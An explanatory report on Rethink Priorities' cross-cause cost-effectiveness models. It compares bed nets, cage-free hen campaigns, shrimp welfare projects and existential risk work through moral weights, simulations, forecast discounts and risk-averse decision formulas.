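# Rethink Priorities' cross-cause models: comparing AI risk, global health and animal welfare

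## How the 2023 model puts people, animals and existential risk on one scale

Cause prioritisation is the problem of dividing money between broad kinds of charitable work. In effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, the main candidates are global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Comparing a malaria charity with a campaign to help laying hens, or with research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), is harder than comparing two malaria charities because it also requires judgements about whose welfare counts, how much it counts, and how much weight a donor should give to a small chance of an enormous benefit.

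Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded in 2018, has tried to make such comparisons in explicit models. In *Rethink Priorities 2025 Results, 2026 Plans, and Funding Needs*, Davis (2025) recalls that the founders saw too few organisations doing the comparative analysis that good allocation needs. In late 2023, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team published a series of reports called "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation", or CURVE. Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck wrote in their introduction to the series that the team wanted to examine whether donors should always choose whatever maximises expected value, and whether anyone who does so must put existential risk first.

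The series has three parts. In the first, the team examined alternatives to maximising expected value. They argued that contractualism, the theory that morality is about what people can justify to those their actions affect, favours the surest global health work over existential risk work and probably over most animal work. Two further reports in this part deal with risk aversion. In the second part, the team kept expected value and tested whether existential risk work then ranks first as clearly as many of its supporters suppose. The third part contains a software tool for comparing causes and an essay by Rethink Priorities' two chief executives at the time on setting the organisation's own priorities. Fischer and Clatterbuck said explicitly that the series does not defend any particular split of the money.

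### Expected value and large numbers

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Laura Duffy gives an example in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), the CURVE report on risk. Option A saves ten people with 99% certainty, so its expected value is 9.9 lives. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 12 lives. A donor who maximises expected value picks B, even though that choice nearly always saves no one. The donor would still pick B if it had a one in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people, because its expected value would still be 12 lives.

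In an expected value calculation, a proportionally larger payoff makes up for a lower probability. Insects and shrimp are less likely than people to be sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, but they are so numerous that even a small probability of sentience can give them the higher total expected value. Jeff Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". The number of possible future people has a similar effect. If humanity might last a million years instead of a few centuries, even a tiny increase in the odds of the longer future is worth more, in expectation, than a large and certain benefit to people alive now.

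Fischer and Clatterbuck extend the reasoning to a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. However little you believe the stranger, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value if the promised reward is big enough. They grant that formidable philosophical arguments support maximising expected value, but argue only that consequences like these are reason enough to study the alternatives.

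### How the model works

The software tool is called the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. This report calls it "the 2023 model" because Rethink Priorities released a successor in 2026. Eight people designed and wrote it, including Derek Shiller, who also wrote the overview that Rethink Priorities published with it. Rethink Priorities still linked to the tool from its website in July 2026.

For inputs such as the share of hens that a campaign will reach, users of the model choose a range and a type of probability distribution, or keep the default. The program then draws 150,000 random values from each distribution and calculates the project's effect once for each set of values. This produces a spread of results, whose average approximates the expected value.

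Shiller and colleagues also simulated the chance that a project fails. Suppose a project would avert 100 units of harm if it worked and has a 30% chance of failing. A flat discount would record 70 units in every run. The 2023 model instead draws success or failure at random in each run, so about 70% of runs show 100 and the rest show zero. Both methods average 70, but only the simulation shows that the money may achieve nothing, which anyone averse to risk needs to know. If the project can backfire, by worsening the harm it was meant to reduce, failed runs can also show a negative number.

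The results are in DALY equivalents averted per $1,000 of additional spending. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to early death, or to illness in proportion to its severity. This measure can be averaged across simulated runs even if the project does nothing in some of them, because those runs count as zero. With the cost per DALY averted, which health economists quote more often, a single such run would make the average infinite.

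The estimates expressed in this common unit come from three sub-models, which differ a good deal in how much they calculate. For global health, the team took existing estimates from sources such as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and put distributions around them to express uncertainty. The animal sub-model calculates its estimates from the size of the farmed population, the proportion a project will affect, the improvement in each animal's welfare, and the cost. The existential risk sub-model estimates the years of human life that a project saves by preventing catastrophes, by default over the next thousand years. A separate module estimates the value of research that might improve global health or animal projects.

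One reader objected that this makes the outputs less comparable than the shared unit suggests. Existential risk projects get credit for benefits over a thousand years, while a cash transfer gets no credit for raising a local economy's long-term growth. Rethink Priorities replied that it had counted the kind of value people traditionally ascribe to each sort of work, and that side effects would add so much noise that the choice of which ones to include might determine the answer. This is a fair account of the difficulty, but it concedes the objection, because a shared unit does not guarantee that the model has counted the same things for each cause.

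The overview lists other limits. The program draws each input independently, although some are surely correlated. For example, the number of shrimp on farms probably affects the proportion that a project can reach. A commenter suspected a related problem when users compare two projects. If the program draws the probability of shrimp sentience separately for each of two shrimp projects, it ignores the fact that both depend on the same answer, and so understates how confidently users can rank them. The model also can't account for mistakes in its own structure. If Shiller and colleagues left out something important, the results will be inaccurate and their spread will look narrower than it should. Even if the structure is right, a user who knows almost nothing about an input must still set its bounds, which can make a guess look like a measured range.

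The model also covers a narrow range of projects. The animal sub-model covers projects that reduce suffering on farms but not the promotion of vegetarianism, and the existential risk sub-model leaves out attempts to improve how institutions make decisions.

The team set out to supply authoritative default inputs but could not agree on them. In the discussion below the overview, Rethink Priorities advised users to put "very little trust" in the defaults for individual projects. A critic replied that most people would use them anyway, and the team accepted the criticism as fair. Any figure quoted from the 2023 model is therefore a result for one set of inputs, which Rethink Priorities may not endorse.

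### From a hen's pain to a human unit

The model puts a hen on the same scale as a child with malaria by using a moral weight, the factor that converts an animal's welfare into the human unit. The moral weight is the probability that the animal is sentient multiplied by its welfare range, which is how much better and worse its life can go, relative to a human's, if it is sentient. The product is an expected value, since an animal that is not sentient contributes nothing.

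For hens, Duffy used a mean welfare range of 0.29 and a probability of sentience of about 90%, following the broad results of Rethink Priorities' earlier Moral Weight Project. Multiplying these gives about 0.26, so averting a year's worth of harm to a hen counts roughly a quarter as much as averting the equivalent harm to a person. For shrimp, the mean welfare range was 0.44 and the probability of sentience was 40%, which gives about 0.18.

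Shrimp have a higher mean welfare range than hens because Duffy was less sure about shrimp. Duffy placed the hen's range between 0.02 and 1 with 90% confidence, and the shrimp's between 0.01 and 2. Both distributions are lognormal, so they are symmetric in ratios and have a long upper tail. The midpoint of each is the square root of the product of its two bounds, about 0.14, so Duffy's best single guess was the same for a sentient hen and a sentient shrimp. But the extra uncertainty about shrimp stretches the upper tail, which Duffy capped at five times the human range, and a few very large values there pull up the mean. Shiller and colleagues noticed the same effect across the 2023 model, where much of the expected value of even fairly ordinary projects came from rare combinations of extreme inputs.

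The rest of the calculation for hens concerns campaigns that press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged birds. Rethink Priorities staff went through it in the comments on *What do RP's tools tell us about giving $100M*, a post comparing animal welfare with global health:

1. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, estimates how long hens spend in pain of different intensities. Duffy compared its descriptions of pain with those of human conditions in the Global Burden of Disease study, and so arrived at a DALY value for a year of each. On average, a year of "disabling" pain came to about 6 DALYs and a year of "hurtful" pain to about 0.16.
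2. Moving a hen out of a cage averts about 0.1 hen DALYs a year, and a dollar of campaigning reaches a little over two hens. That makes roughly 0.23 hen DALYs per dollar per year.
3. The effect lasts about 14 years on average, so $1,000 averts some 3,220 hen DALYs.
4. Cutting this by about 70% for the welfare range and 10% for the chance that hens are not sentient leaves about 900 DALY equivalents.

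This calculation multiplies averages, whereas Duffy ran simulations, so it only approximates the report's result. In the report's summary table, cage-free campaigns score 3, which means roughly 1,000. One user got 708 from the 2023 model's defaults, which use slightly different inputs.

| Project | Moral weight | DALY equivalents averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets) | 1 | 19 |
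| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | about 0.18 | 38 (at first 30) |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | about 0.26 | roughly 900 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp ponds (hypothetical) | about 0.18 | about 1,500 |

Duffy raised the stunning figure from 30 to 38 after finding an error in the assumed share of shrimp that die before slaughter. The figures for the two shrimp projects differ because slaughter takes up a very small part of a shrimp's life, whereas bad water can last for most of it. No one had priced an ammonia project, so Duffy assumed that it would cost as much, succeed as often and reach as many shrimp as stunning does, and called the result speculative. The comparison with global health depends on the hen figure, which has much better evidence. On these inputs, $1,000 for cage-free campaigns does more than forty times as much good as $1,000 for bed nets.

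When Duffy lowered the hen's welfare range to between 0.01 and 0.04, a more than tenfold reduction on average, cage-free campaigns probably still came out ahead, but by less than a factor of ten. The step-by-step calculation is consistent with this, since a welfare range near 0.02 gives about 60 DALY equivalents, about three times the malaria figure. The hen's overall moral weight would have to fall to about 0.006 for the two to tie. Shrimp stunning has a smaller margin, and halving the shrimp's moral weight is enough to bring it level with bed nets.

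Inputs other than the moral weight can also change the hen figure. A commenter on *What do RP's tools tell us about giving $100M* tried to reproduce it and first found that the tool labelled one input "per dollar" when the program read it as "per $1,000", so hen campaigns looked barely competitive to anyone who typed in published figures. Rethink Priorities confirmed the mistake and said that the displayed defaults were sound. The commenter then replicated Duffy's result, at about 1,200 DALY equivalents, and traced the remaining disagreement to how long a hen lays eggs. With a laying period of about one year for all hens, as in the source of the pain estimates, the result rose to about 2,100. This replication by an outsider is decent evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't test the welfare range, which the commenter adopted unchanged.

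### Disputes over the weights

Some critics doubt that the DALY is the right unit. MHR, a forum commenter, pointed out that since 2010 the official DALY weights have measured health, not wellbeing. Pain relief may transform the last weeks of someone dying of cancer but hardly change the DALY count, so it could be incoherent to convert an animal's suffering into DALYs. MHR did not think this changed the report's conclusions, but worried about using DALYs in models that guide funding. Duffy had already departed from the official scale. It runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, and Duffy gave disabling pain a value of 6. The "DALY equivalent" is in effect a unit of suffering that takes its name and reference point from health statistics. This partly answers the worry about hens, but the malaria figure in the same column is still an ordinary health measure.

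Other readers find the weights themselves implausible. The commenter who rebuilt the hen estimate observed that the tool's default range for chickens, 0.002 to 0.87, averages close to half the weight of a human, and asked whether one should therefore free three caged chickens before one caged person. Most people's intuitions, the commenter wrote, are many orders of magnitude lower. Cutting the bottom of the range ten-thousandfold only moved the result from 708 to 709, because the tool used a normal distribution, whose average barely changed.

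Rethink Priorities replied that a welfare range describes only the distance between an animal's worst and best experiences. A better test would be whether to give an hour's headache to one human or to three chickens. Someone may accept the weights and still favour people out of loyalty to their own kind, or because humans are capable of art and friendship. When the commenter asked, Rethink Priorities confirmed that the global health estimates included none of those considerations. The commenter replied that choosing between bed nets and cage-free campaigns is a choice about how to act, exactly like the choice between the cages. This seems right. The defence works for the welfare ranges as claims about suffering, but it relies on admitting that the final column leaves out reasons many donors hold. Those donors would have to add them themselves.

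Other critics accept the method but dispute the size of the numbers. The usual alternative is to weight animals by neuron count, which gives a shrimp about a millionth of a human's weight. In a comment on *The marginal $100M would be far better spent on animal welfare*, one reader argued that some reasonable comparisons are even less favourable to animals than neuron counts.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on this research, raised the point again in 2026. Rethink Priorities had just launched the Donor Compass, a quiz that turns a donor's moral views into a suggested allocation. Its first question, on how much animals matter, had four possible answers. The lowest was that only humans matter, and the next gave a shrimp 0.1% of a human's moral weight, after allowing for the chance that it is not sentient. Grilo objected that there was no option between zero and 0.1%, where he said many reasonable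 views fall, including those of the philosopher William MacAskill. He proposed letting users raise the ratio of an animal's neurons to a human's to a power between 0 and 2. Most of the disagreement is about this exponent, which no experiment has determined. An exponent of 1 gives the shrimp a millionth of a human's weight, while 0.188, which Grilo found to fit the welfare ranges in Fischer's book on comparing species, gives it about 7%.

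Davis answered that the quiz is a simplification, that the team had cut complexity after feedback from early testers and might revisit the balance, and that people with detailed views on animals should use the tool's advanced mode. Grilo still thought the standard answers should span the range of reasonable disagreement. The gap may matter little for shrimp, because on the 2023 figures a weight of 0.1% already reduces the ammonia project to about 9 DALY equivalents, below bed nets, and a lower weight would only reduce it further. His objection is stronger as a criticism of the defaults, since people drawn to a short quiz are the least likely to open the advanced mode.

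Grilo has also raised an objection from the opposite side. Hens in different housing eat different amounts of feed, and growing that feed takes land, which changes how many ants and termites live in the soil. Using the weights in Fischer's book, he estimated that cage-free campaigns affect those insects far more than they affect hens, though nobody knows whether the effect on the insects is good or bad. Duffy replied that the team does not model second-order effects because it lacks a framework that would treat them evenly across all projects. Fischer has described insects as fairly close to his limit. He finds the evidence of sentience reasonably compelling for some orders of insects and far weaker for smaller arthropods such as mites.

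## Existential risk: the chance of success and the length of the future

The figures for hens and bed nets start from observed costs and effects. Nobody has observed a prevented extinction, so for existential risk Shiller and colleagues had to guess how much a project changes the risk and how long humanity would then last.

Rethink Priorities assumed that a project changes the yearly risk of catastrophe or extinction for a few decades and not afterwards. The benefit is the extra human life-years that follow if the project gets humanity through that period. In most simulated runs the project makes no difference, because either no catastrophe would have happened without it or one happens anyway. In a few runs humanity survives where it would have died out. In others the project backfires and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings give AI projects a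 nontrivial chance of backfiring, because the team thought that work that can lower some risks could also raise them.

The comments below Rethink Priorities' overview give some of the 2023 defaults for AI. A "small-scale" project reduced the absolute risk by between one and 55 in a million. A "megaproject" cost $8 billion to $20 billion, had a 3% chance of success, and after further multipliers lowered existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. One reader found both estimates too pessimistic. Rethink Priorities answered that money may not solve the technical problems if they are very hard and is not needed if they are easy, and that even a good solution would face a political struggle to get it adopted. The team agreed with another reader that it made little sense for the megaproject to be more likely to fail than the small-scale project.

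### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a project costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of affecting extinction risk. If it does, it has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.0001, or three in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, each future year counted adds 240,000 expected life-years, or 2.4 per $1,000 spent.

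When only the number of years changes, the project yields 240 life-years per $1,000 over a century, 2,400 over a thousand years, and 2.4 million over a million years. If a life-year equals one DALY equivalent, the project overtakes bed nets (19 per $1,000) after eight years and cage-free campaigns (roughly 900) after about 375.

Rethink Priorities called the 2023 model's default limit of 1,000 years a compromise because the team disagreed about the right figure. Users who extend the period can let humanity settle space at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume grows with the cube of both speed and time. Shiller and colleagues found that the speed of settlement and the time until extinction determine nearly all of the result, and that the value of each individual life makes little difference by comparison.

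### Why the average does not settle

In the hypothetical project, the intervention prevents extinction in about one run in 25,000 and causes it in one in 100,000. The other runs, more than 99.99% of the total, have a value of zero. The average is high only because the value of each prevented extinction includes everyone who lives afterwards.

A sample of 150,000 runs should therefore contain about six rescues and one or two disasters. If possible futures differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the average will be positive or negative depending on whether the biggest future among those few runs belongs to a rescue or a disaster. When Shiller and colleagues allowed a long future, their result swung between positive and negative from one simulation to the next, and evened out only with billions of samples. A billion runs of the invented project would contain about 40,000 rescues and 10,000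 disasters.

One reader asked why the team hadn't calculated the average exactly. A contractor who had helped build the model replied that this was too much work at the time, and later wrote some of the code unpaid. An exact method would stop the swings, but the answer would still depend on very rare outcomes and on links between inputs that the model treats as independent. In Shiller's example, projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity spreads quickly, and the expected value might then be massively negative.

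Other critics thought the model greatly undervalued the future. One estimated that surviving the present danger would be worth the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives. Another pointed out that, at today's population, that many lives would require an existential risk of about 10^-60 per century. Rethink Priorities agreed that its model underestimates the far future, but replied that larger populations raise the payoff without changing the risk that the money has no effect. A donor who dislikes long odds therefore has as much reason to hesitate as before.

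### Counting only the next few generations

Some supporters of existential risk work say that preventing the deaths of people alive now and their near descendants is reason enough to do it, even without counting the far future. Laura Duffy tested this for the CURVE series by counting only the next 120 to 180 years and assuming a population and quality of life close to today's. Duffy modeled twelve versions of a hypothetical $100 million project, varying the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the sizes of a success and a backfire. The table gives some of the results. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

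| Project | Expected cut in risk, basis points per $1 billion | DALY equivalents averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious version | 0.2 | 13 |
| Bed nets | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare range | – | 73 |
| Plausible, less cautious version | 1.6 | 188 |
| Best version Duffy did not call implausible | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' welfare range | – | 1,132 |
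| Version Duffy called implausible | 72 | 8,525 |

Duffy treats two causes as competitive if they are within a factor of ten of each other. In their introduction to the series, Rethink Priorities' Fischer and Clatterbuck concluded that plausible existential risk projects are competitive with animal work and probably at most ten times as cost-effective as global health. The first claim fits the table, although the most cautious projects are much less cost-effective than the work on hens. The second slightly understates the advantage over global health, since projects that cut risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion are ten times as cost-effective as bed nets, and the best project Duffy considered possible is 44 times as cost-effective.

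The default megaproject would be among these more optimistic cases if its 0.6% means percentage points, because it would then reduce risk by between 3 and 7.5 basis points per $1 billion. So the default is quite optimistic by Duffy's standards, although a reader criticized it as too gloomy.

Several of Duffy's assumptions also favour existential risk work, including that every project has a positive expected effect and that a backfire is never larger than the success would have been. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an earlier rough estimate, similarly found that existential risk work is about as cost-effective as near-term causes if only current lives count. It comes out far ahead of everything else only if more distant generations are counted too.

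### What happens to the risk afterwards

The value of those generations depends on the dangers that come after the project ends. Muñoz Morán (2023), in *How bad would human extinction be?*, calculates the expected value of the future by taking the value of each year, multiplying it by the chance that humanity is still alive, and adding up the results:

V = Σ v_t × (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_t)

Here v_t is the value of year t if humanity reaches it, and r_t is the risk of extinction in that year. A project lowers r_t for some number of years, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. The project's value is V with it minus V without it.

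An example in Rethink Priorities' abridged version of the report assumes an existential risk of 0.22% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. It also assumes that the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 times the value of the present year. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year throughout, it would be worth only about 2.5 times that value. Averting a catastrophe now is less valuable if later risks are high, because humanity would probably soon succumb to another. Toby Ord, Thomas Adamczewski and David Thorstad had already found this in simpler models that measured time in centuries.

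Muñoz Morán combined four paths for risk with five for the growth of value, and calculated the value of a 0.01% reduction in risk in each of the 20 cases. When the reduction lasted equally long in every case, the highest value was about eight orders of magnitude above the lowest. Under a time of perils, in which risk is high now and falls to a low level if humanity survives, the reduction was 11 million times as valuable with cubic growth as with constant value. Adding a second dangerous period later lowered its value by only about a quarter. Making the reduction last longer raised its value by up to 30 times, but Muñoz Morán doubted that the effect often lasts more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing a little later.

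All 20 totals are finite because the risk never falls to zero, and commenters objected to this minimum risk. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the chance of lasting another million years is about 10^-43. One commenter said this "basically amounts to assuming" that a long-lived advanced civilisation is impossible. Another cited the researcher Carl Shulman's guess that the long-run risk is one in a million per century.

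With a constant population, the expected length of the future is roughly one divided by the yearly risk, so Shulman's lower figure extends it from 10,000 years to 100 million. If value grows with the cube of time, total value is proportional to the fourth power of that length, so it rises by a factor of 10^16. Muñoz Morán replied that a much lower floor might be more realistic, and warned readers not to anchor on any set of defaults.

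### Will the danger pass?

In *Charting the precipice* (2023), David Bernard examines the reasons for expecting existential risk to fall. Bernard considers a version of the time of perils hypothesis that is influential among people who worry about AI. This version makes four claims: existential risk is high now and people can reduce it; AI that shares human aims will lower it and keep it low; the future that follows will be long, large and good; and securing that future has overwhelming moral weight. Bernard divides these claims into 18 premises, including that some misaligned AI systems will seek power and that the lives of future animals will not be too bad.

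Bernard thinks a low credence in the whole story is reasonable, and says that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. But the list doesn't establish that figure, because Bernard put no probabilities on the premises and allowed that some might be unnecessary. If all 18 were needed and each had a 75% chance given the ones before it, the story would have a probability of about 0.6%. At 95% each, it would be about 40%. Some of the premises also look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2023, especially that developers can build AI systems able to plan and act, and that they will have strong incentives to deploy them.

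Anyone who simply maximises expected value can accept Bernard's low credence in the time of perils and still favour existential risk work. Suppose there is a 99% chance that extinction risk stays at 0.22% a year for ever and a 1% chance that it soon drops to Shulman's figure. The invented project is then worth more than two million life-years per $1,000, nearly all of them from the 1% case. Doubts about the time of perils make existential risk work less likely to produce a very large benefit, but its expected value remains huge.

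### Should uncertainty shrink the far future?

In another report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard questions the estimate itself, because a forecast of what a project will do in 500 years is much less reliable than a forecast for next year. In Bayesian updating, a person starts with a prior belief and moves it towards new evidence by an amount that depends on how reliable the evidence is. Bernard's prior was that a project has no effect on average. The weight on a forecast is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the forecast's error.

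To measure the error, Bernard took eight randomised trials of development programmes, including deworming in Kenya and cash grants in Uganda. He used a statistical method to predict each programme's later effects from its early ones, then compared the predictions with what happened. The error grew gradually and roughly linearly over horizons of one to 20 years. If that trend continued, a forecast would retain 10% of its face value after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. The report's summary gives these figures for its preferred estimate, but the introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, about three times as long.

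The summary's figures imply a weight of roughly 1/(1 + t/62) in year t. Applied to the invented project, with constant population and no later extinction, it gives these results:

| Years counted | Life-years per $1,000, no discount | With Bernard's discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 | about 140 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | about 420 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 million | about 1,450 |

Here the discount removes almost all of the astronomical value. The project is only somewhat ahead of cage-free campaigns if the future lasts a million years, and behind them if it lasts a thousand. With cubic growth, however, the value of a year rises much faster than its weight falls, so the total still grows enormously. *When decay meets stakes* argues more generally that worse forecasts need not rule out long-term priorities if the stakes grow with the horizon.

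Another dispute is about the variance of the prior, which Bernard kept the same for every year for simplicity. A commenter on Jack M's essay about the series thought it should grow as fast as the variance of the error. The ratio between the two would then stay fixed, so distance in time would bring no extra discount. For a cash grant, Bernard's assumption seems generous if anything, because most effects of a grant probably fade. But the world in a thousand years could be empty or hold far more people than today's, so the range of possible effects of having prevented extinction does widen with time. Twenty years of data on deworming and cash grants can't be used to estimate how quickly. Some discount for unreliable forecasts seems right, but the one in the table is little more than an illustration when applied to extinction.

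### Does existential risk still come first?

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence: The Good and the Gaps*, Jack M (2023), who blogs on economics and ethics, accepts much of this but still favours work on existential risk. He agrees that such work may be overwhelmingly valuable only if value grows fast, dangerous periods are few and a project's effects last. But he gives most credence to maximising expected value and weights moral theories by his credence in them, so an enormous value under that theory would outweigh the rest.

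Jack M also thinks the series examined too narrow a target. Avoiding extinction this century does not prevent it in the next, whereas some other outcomes might be hard to reverse. If the first very powerful AI fixes the values that govern the future, it may matter a great deal who builds it. If people create sentient machines, the machines' initial level of welfare may persist. He calls these ideas speculative and concedes that locking in a better future is worth little if extinction follows anyway. He still directs people towards reducing existential risk, "albeit with a bit more trepidation".

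The gap he describes is real, since Shiller and colleagues left out trajectory changes because they could not model them confidently. A reader had complained that a project which helped to build an aligned superintelligence might lower risk permanently. But Jack M does not estimate how likely such projects are to work. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) also conclude, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, that it is not in standard population models, where other interventions can also have lasting benefits.

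In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo multiplies a typical estimate of the risk reduction that a dollar buys, about 2 × 10^-13, by an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, and gets about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. He rejects this result because it assumes that lowering the risk of early extinction raises the chance of the very best futures in proportion. He expects the probability to move mostly to worlds only slightly better than early extinction, such as one where the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is far more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars. He therefore approves of the 2023 model's 1,000-year limit.

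Muñoz Morán's formula suggests why many people disagree with Grilo. If a project prevents extinction this decade and later risks are unaffected, it raises the chance of reaching every later year by the same proportion. Grilo is right only if a world saved from one disaster is unusually likely to face another soon, or if the project merely postponed the disaster. Either is possible, but he assumes something like this in his sketch of the probabilities without showing that it is true. His request for evidence that real projects have permanent effects is better justified, because the risk reductions in these calculations are nearly always guesses.

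In the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement of its 2026 model, Duffy wrote that the model largely assumes a time of perils, so even a temporary cut in risk improves the odds of reaching every later year. Duffy called this a weakness because risk might stay flat or rise and fall many times. The team chose the assumption partly because it keeps the calculation tractable, and partly because people who work on catastrophic risks would consider it a fair picture of their field. The second reason does not show that the assumption is true.

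The choice matters because any weight well above zero on effects more than 500 years away gives these projects a very large score. Five of the model's 14 worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical commitments, partly offset this because they give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. These five have 30% of the total credence. Duffy suggested that later versions could include other risk paths and a discount like Bernard's. The discount would have to apply year by year, because the model now puts the 501st year and the millionth in the same period and gives them the same weight.

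## How attitudes to risk change the ranking

The rankings so far all compare options by their average outcomes. A donor can accept every probability and payoff behind them and still reject the option with the best average, because it may nearly always fail. Economists explain risk aversion mainly by the diminishing returns of money. But the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first, and one commenter on Duffy's report on risk concluded that risk aversion means little outside money. Rethink Priorities' CURVE sequence instead treats risk aversion as an attitude to the gamble itself.

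Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes to risk. Avoid-the-worst risk aversion gives extra weight to preventing the worst states of the world. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that one's action does nothing or does harm. Ambiguity aversion gives less weight to actions whose outcomes have poorly known probabilities.

### Shrimp, people and chickens

In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck uses a hypothetical case to show how much these attitudes differ. One project would help 100 million farmed shrimp, raising the value of each life from −0.01 units to zero. Another, at a similar cost, would help 1,000 people, raising the value of each life from 10 units to 50. The people are certainly sentient, while the shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient. The expected gain is 100,000 units for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people.

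In the worst state of the world, shrimp are sentient and suffer in enormous numbers. Helping shrimp guards against that outcome and helping people does not, so a donor who wants to avoid the worst has even more reason to choose shrimp. The same is true of insects. But a donor who wants to make a difference prefers to help people, because they see a 90% chance that money spent on shrimp would achieve nothing.

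Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, such as the 10%. Clatterbuck compares two people who both think a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. One has watched it land 1,000 times, and the other knows nothing about it. Each can choose between a certain $1 and a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average to both, but the second person may take the dollar if they are averse to ambiguity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has argued that using expected value alone favors options we know less about, because rough estimates leave more room for enormous payoffs.

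Clatterbuck concludes that ambiguity aversion favours either helping people or paying for research on invertebrate sentience, but offers no formal model. In the comments, Clatterbuck said the probability that shrimp are sentient could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 75%. Even at 5%, the shrimp project's expected gain under the invented numbers is 50,000, compared with 40,000 for helping people. Ambiguity aversion would therefore favour helping people only if it penalised the shrimp project more than assuming a 5% probability does.

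### The two formulas

For the first attitude, Clatterbuck uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak. List the possible outcomes from the worst, x_1, to the best, x_n, and let P_i be the probability of getting at least x_i. Then

REU = x_1 + Σ r(P_i) × (x_i − x_{i−1}), summed from i = 2 to n

The donor is certain to get at least the worst outcome, and the formula multiplies each step up from it by r(P_i). If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected value. Buchak's working example is r(P) = P², which gives less weight to the better outcomes. A coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 then has an expected value of $50 but a risk-weighted value of −$100 + 0.25 × $300 = −$25.

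In the shrimp case, doing nothing leaves a world worth −990,000 if shrimp are sentient and 10,000 if they are not. Its risk-weighted value is −990,000 + 0.81 × 1,000,000 = −180,000. Helping people raises this value to −140,000, and helping shrimp raises it to 10,000. The gain from helping shrimp is now 190,000, as if their chance of sentience were 19%.

The difference-making version replaces each outcome with d_i, the outcome minus what would have happened in the same circumstances if the donor had done nothing. It ranks these differences from worst to best and applies the same formula:

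DMREU = d_1 + Σ r(P_i) × (d_i − d_{i−1})

The shrimp project then scores 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the people project still scores 40,000. Clatterbuck adds a third project that raises the welfare of a million chickens from −1 to 1, with a 90% chance that chickens are sentient.

| Gain over doing nothing | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help shrimp | 100,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
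| Help people | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Help chickens | 1,800,000 | 1,820,000 | 1,620,000 |

Two of Clatterbuck's figures for the chicken comparison don't follow from the formulas, and the table corrects them. Chickens come out well ahead either way, because they are both numerous and probably sentient.

The reversal between shrimp and people is less secure. With these payoffs, shrimp rank higher again if their chance of sentience is above 20%, and Duffy's average estimate is 40%. A donor could also spread money over several species that may or may not be sentient. Clatterbuck imagines someone who thinks five kinds of invertebrate each have a 10% chance of being sentient, and so expects a 50% chance of helping at least one that is. If the five chances are independent, the correct figure is 41%. If sentience evolved rarely and related species share it, spreading the money helps much less.

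Clatterbuck prefers this approach because it doesn't imply that the same pain matters less in a shrimp than in a human. A donor could get a similar ranking by multiplying human welfare by ten, but Clatterbuck considers any such multiplier arbitrary.

### How little aversion it takes

Take Duffy's options A and B again: a 99% chance of saving 10 people, or a 1% chance of saving 1,200. Duffy describes a donor's difference-making aversion by asking what chance of saving 1,000 people would persuade the donor to give up saving 10 for certain. Someone who maximises expected value needs 1%. Suppose a donor needs 3%, and the risk function is a power of the probability, as in Buchak's example. Then 0.03^k × 1,000 = 10, so k is about 1.313. The two options score

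- 10 × 0.99^1.313, or about 9.9
- 1,200 × 0.01^1.313, or about 2.8

The gamble has the higher expected value, but this donor rejects it. Duffy's "moderate" level is 5%, which would make k about 1.54 and the gamble worth about one life. Clatterbuck's P² is stricter and corresponds to needing 10%.

Extinction work fares even worse under the same formula. If survival is worth V, the invented extinction project, with its one rescue in 25,000 runs and one disaster in 100,000, has an expected value of 0.00003V. At the 3% level, the chance of success adds only about 0.0000017V, while the chance of backfire subtracts about 0.000013V. The total is negative, and a longer future makes it more negative by raising V. The total becomes negative once the donor needs a chance of about 1.7% instead of 1%, which is very mild risk aversion by everyday standards.

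### Duffy's results

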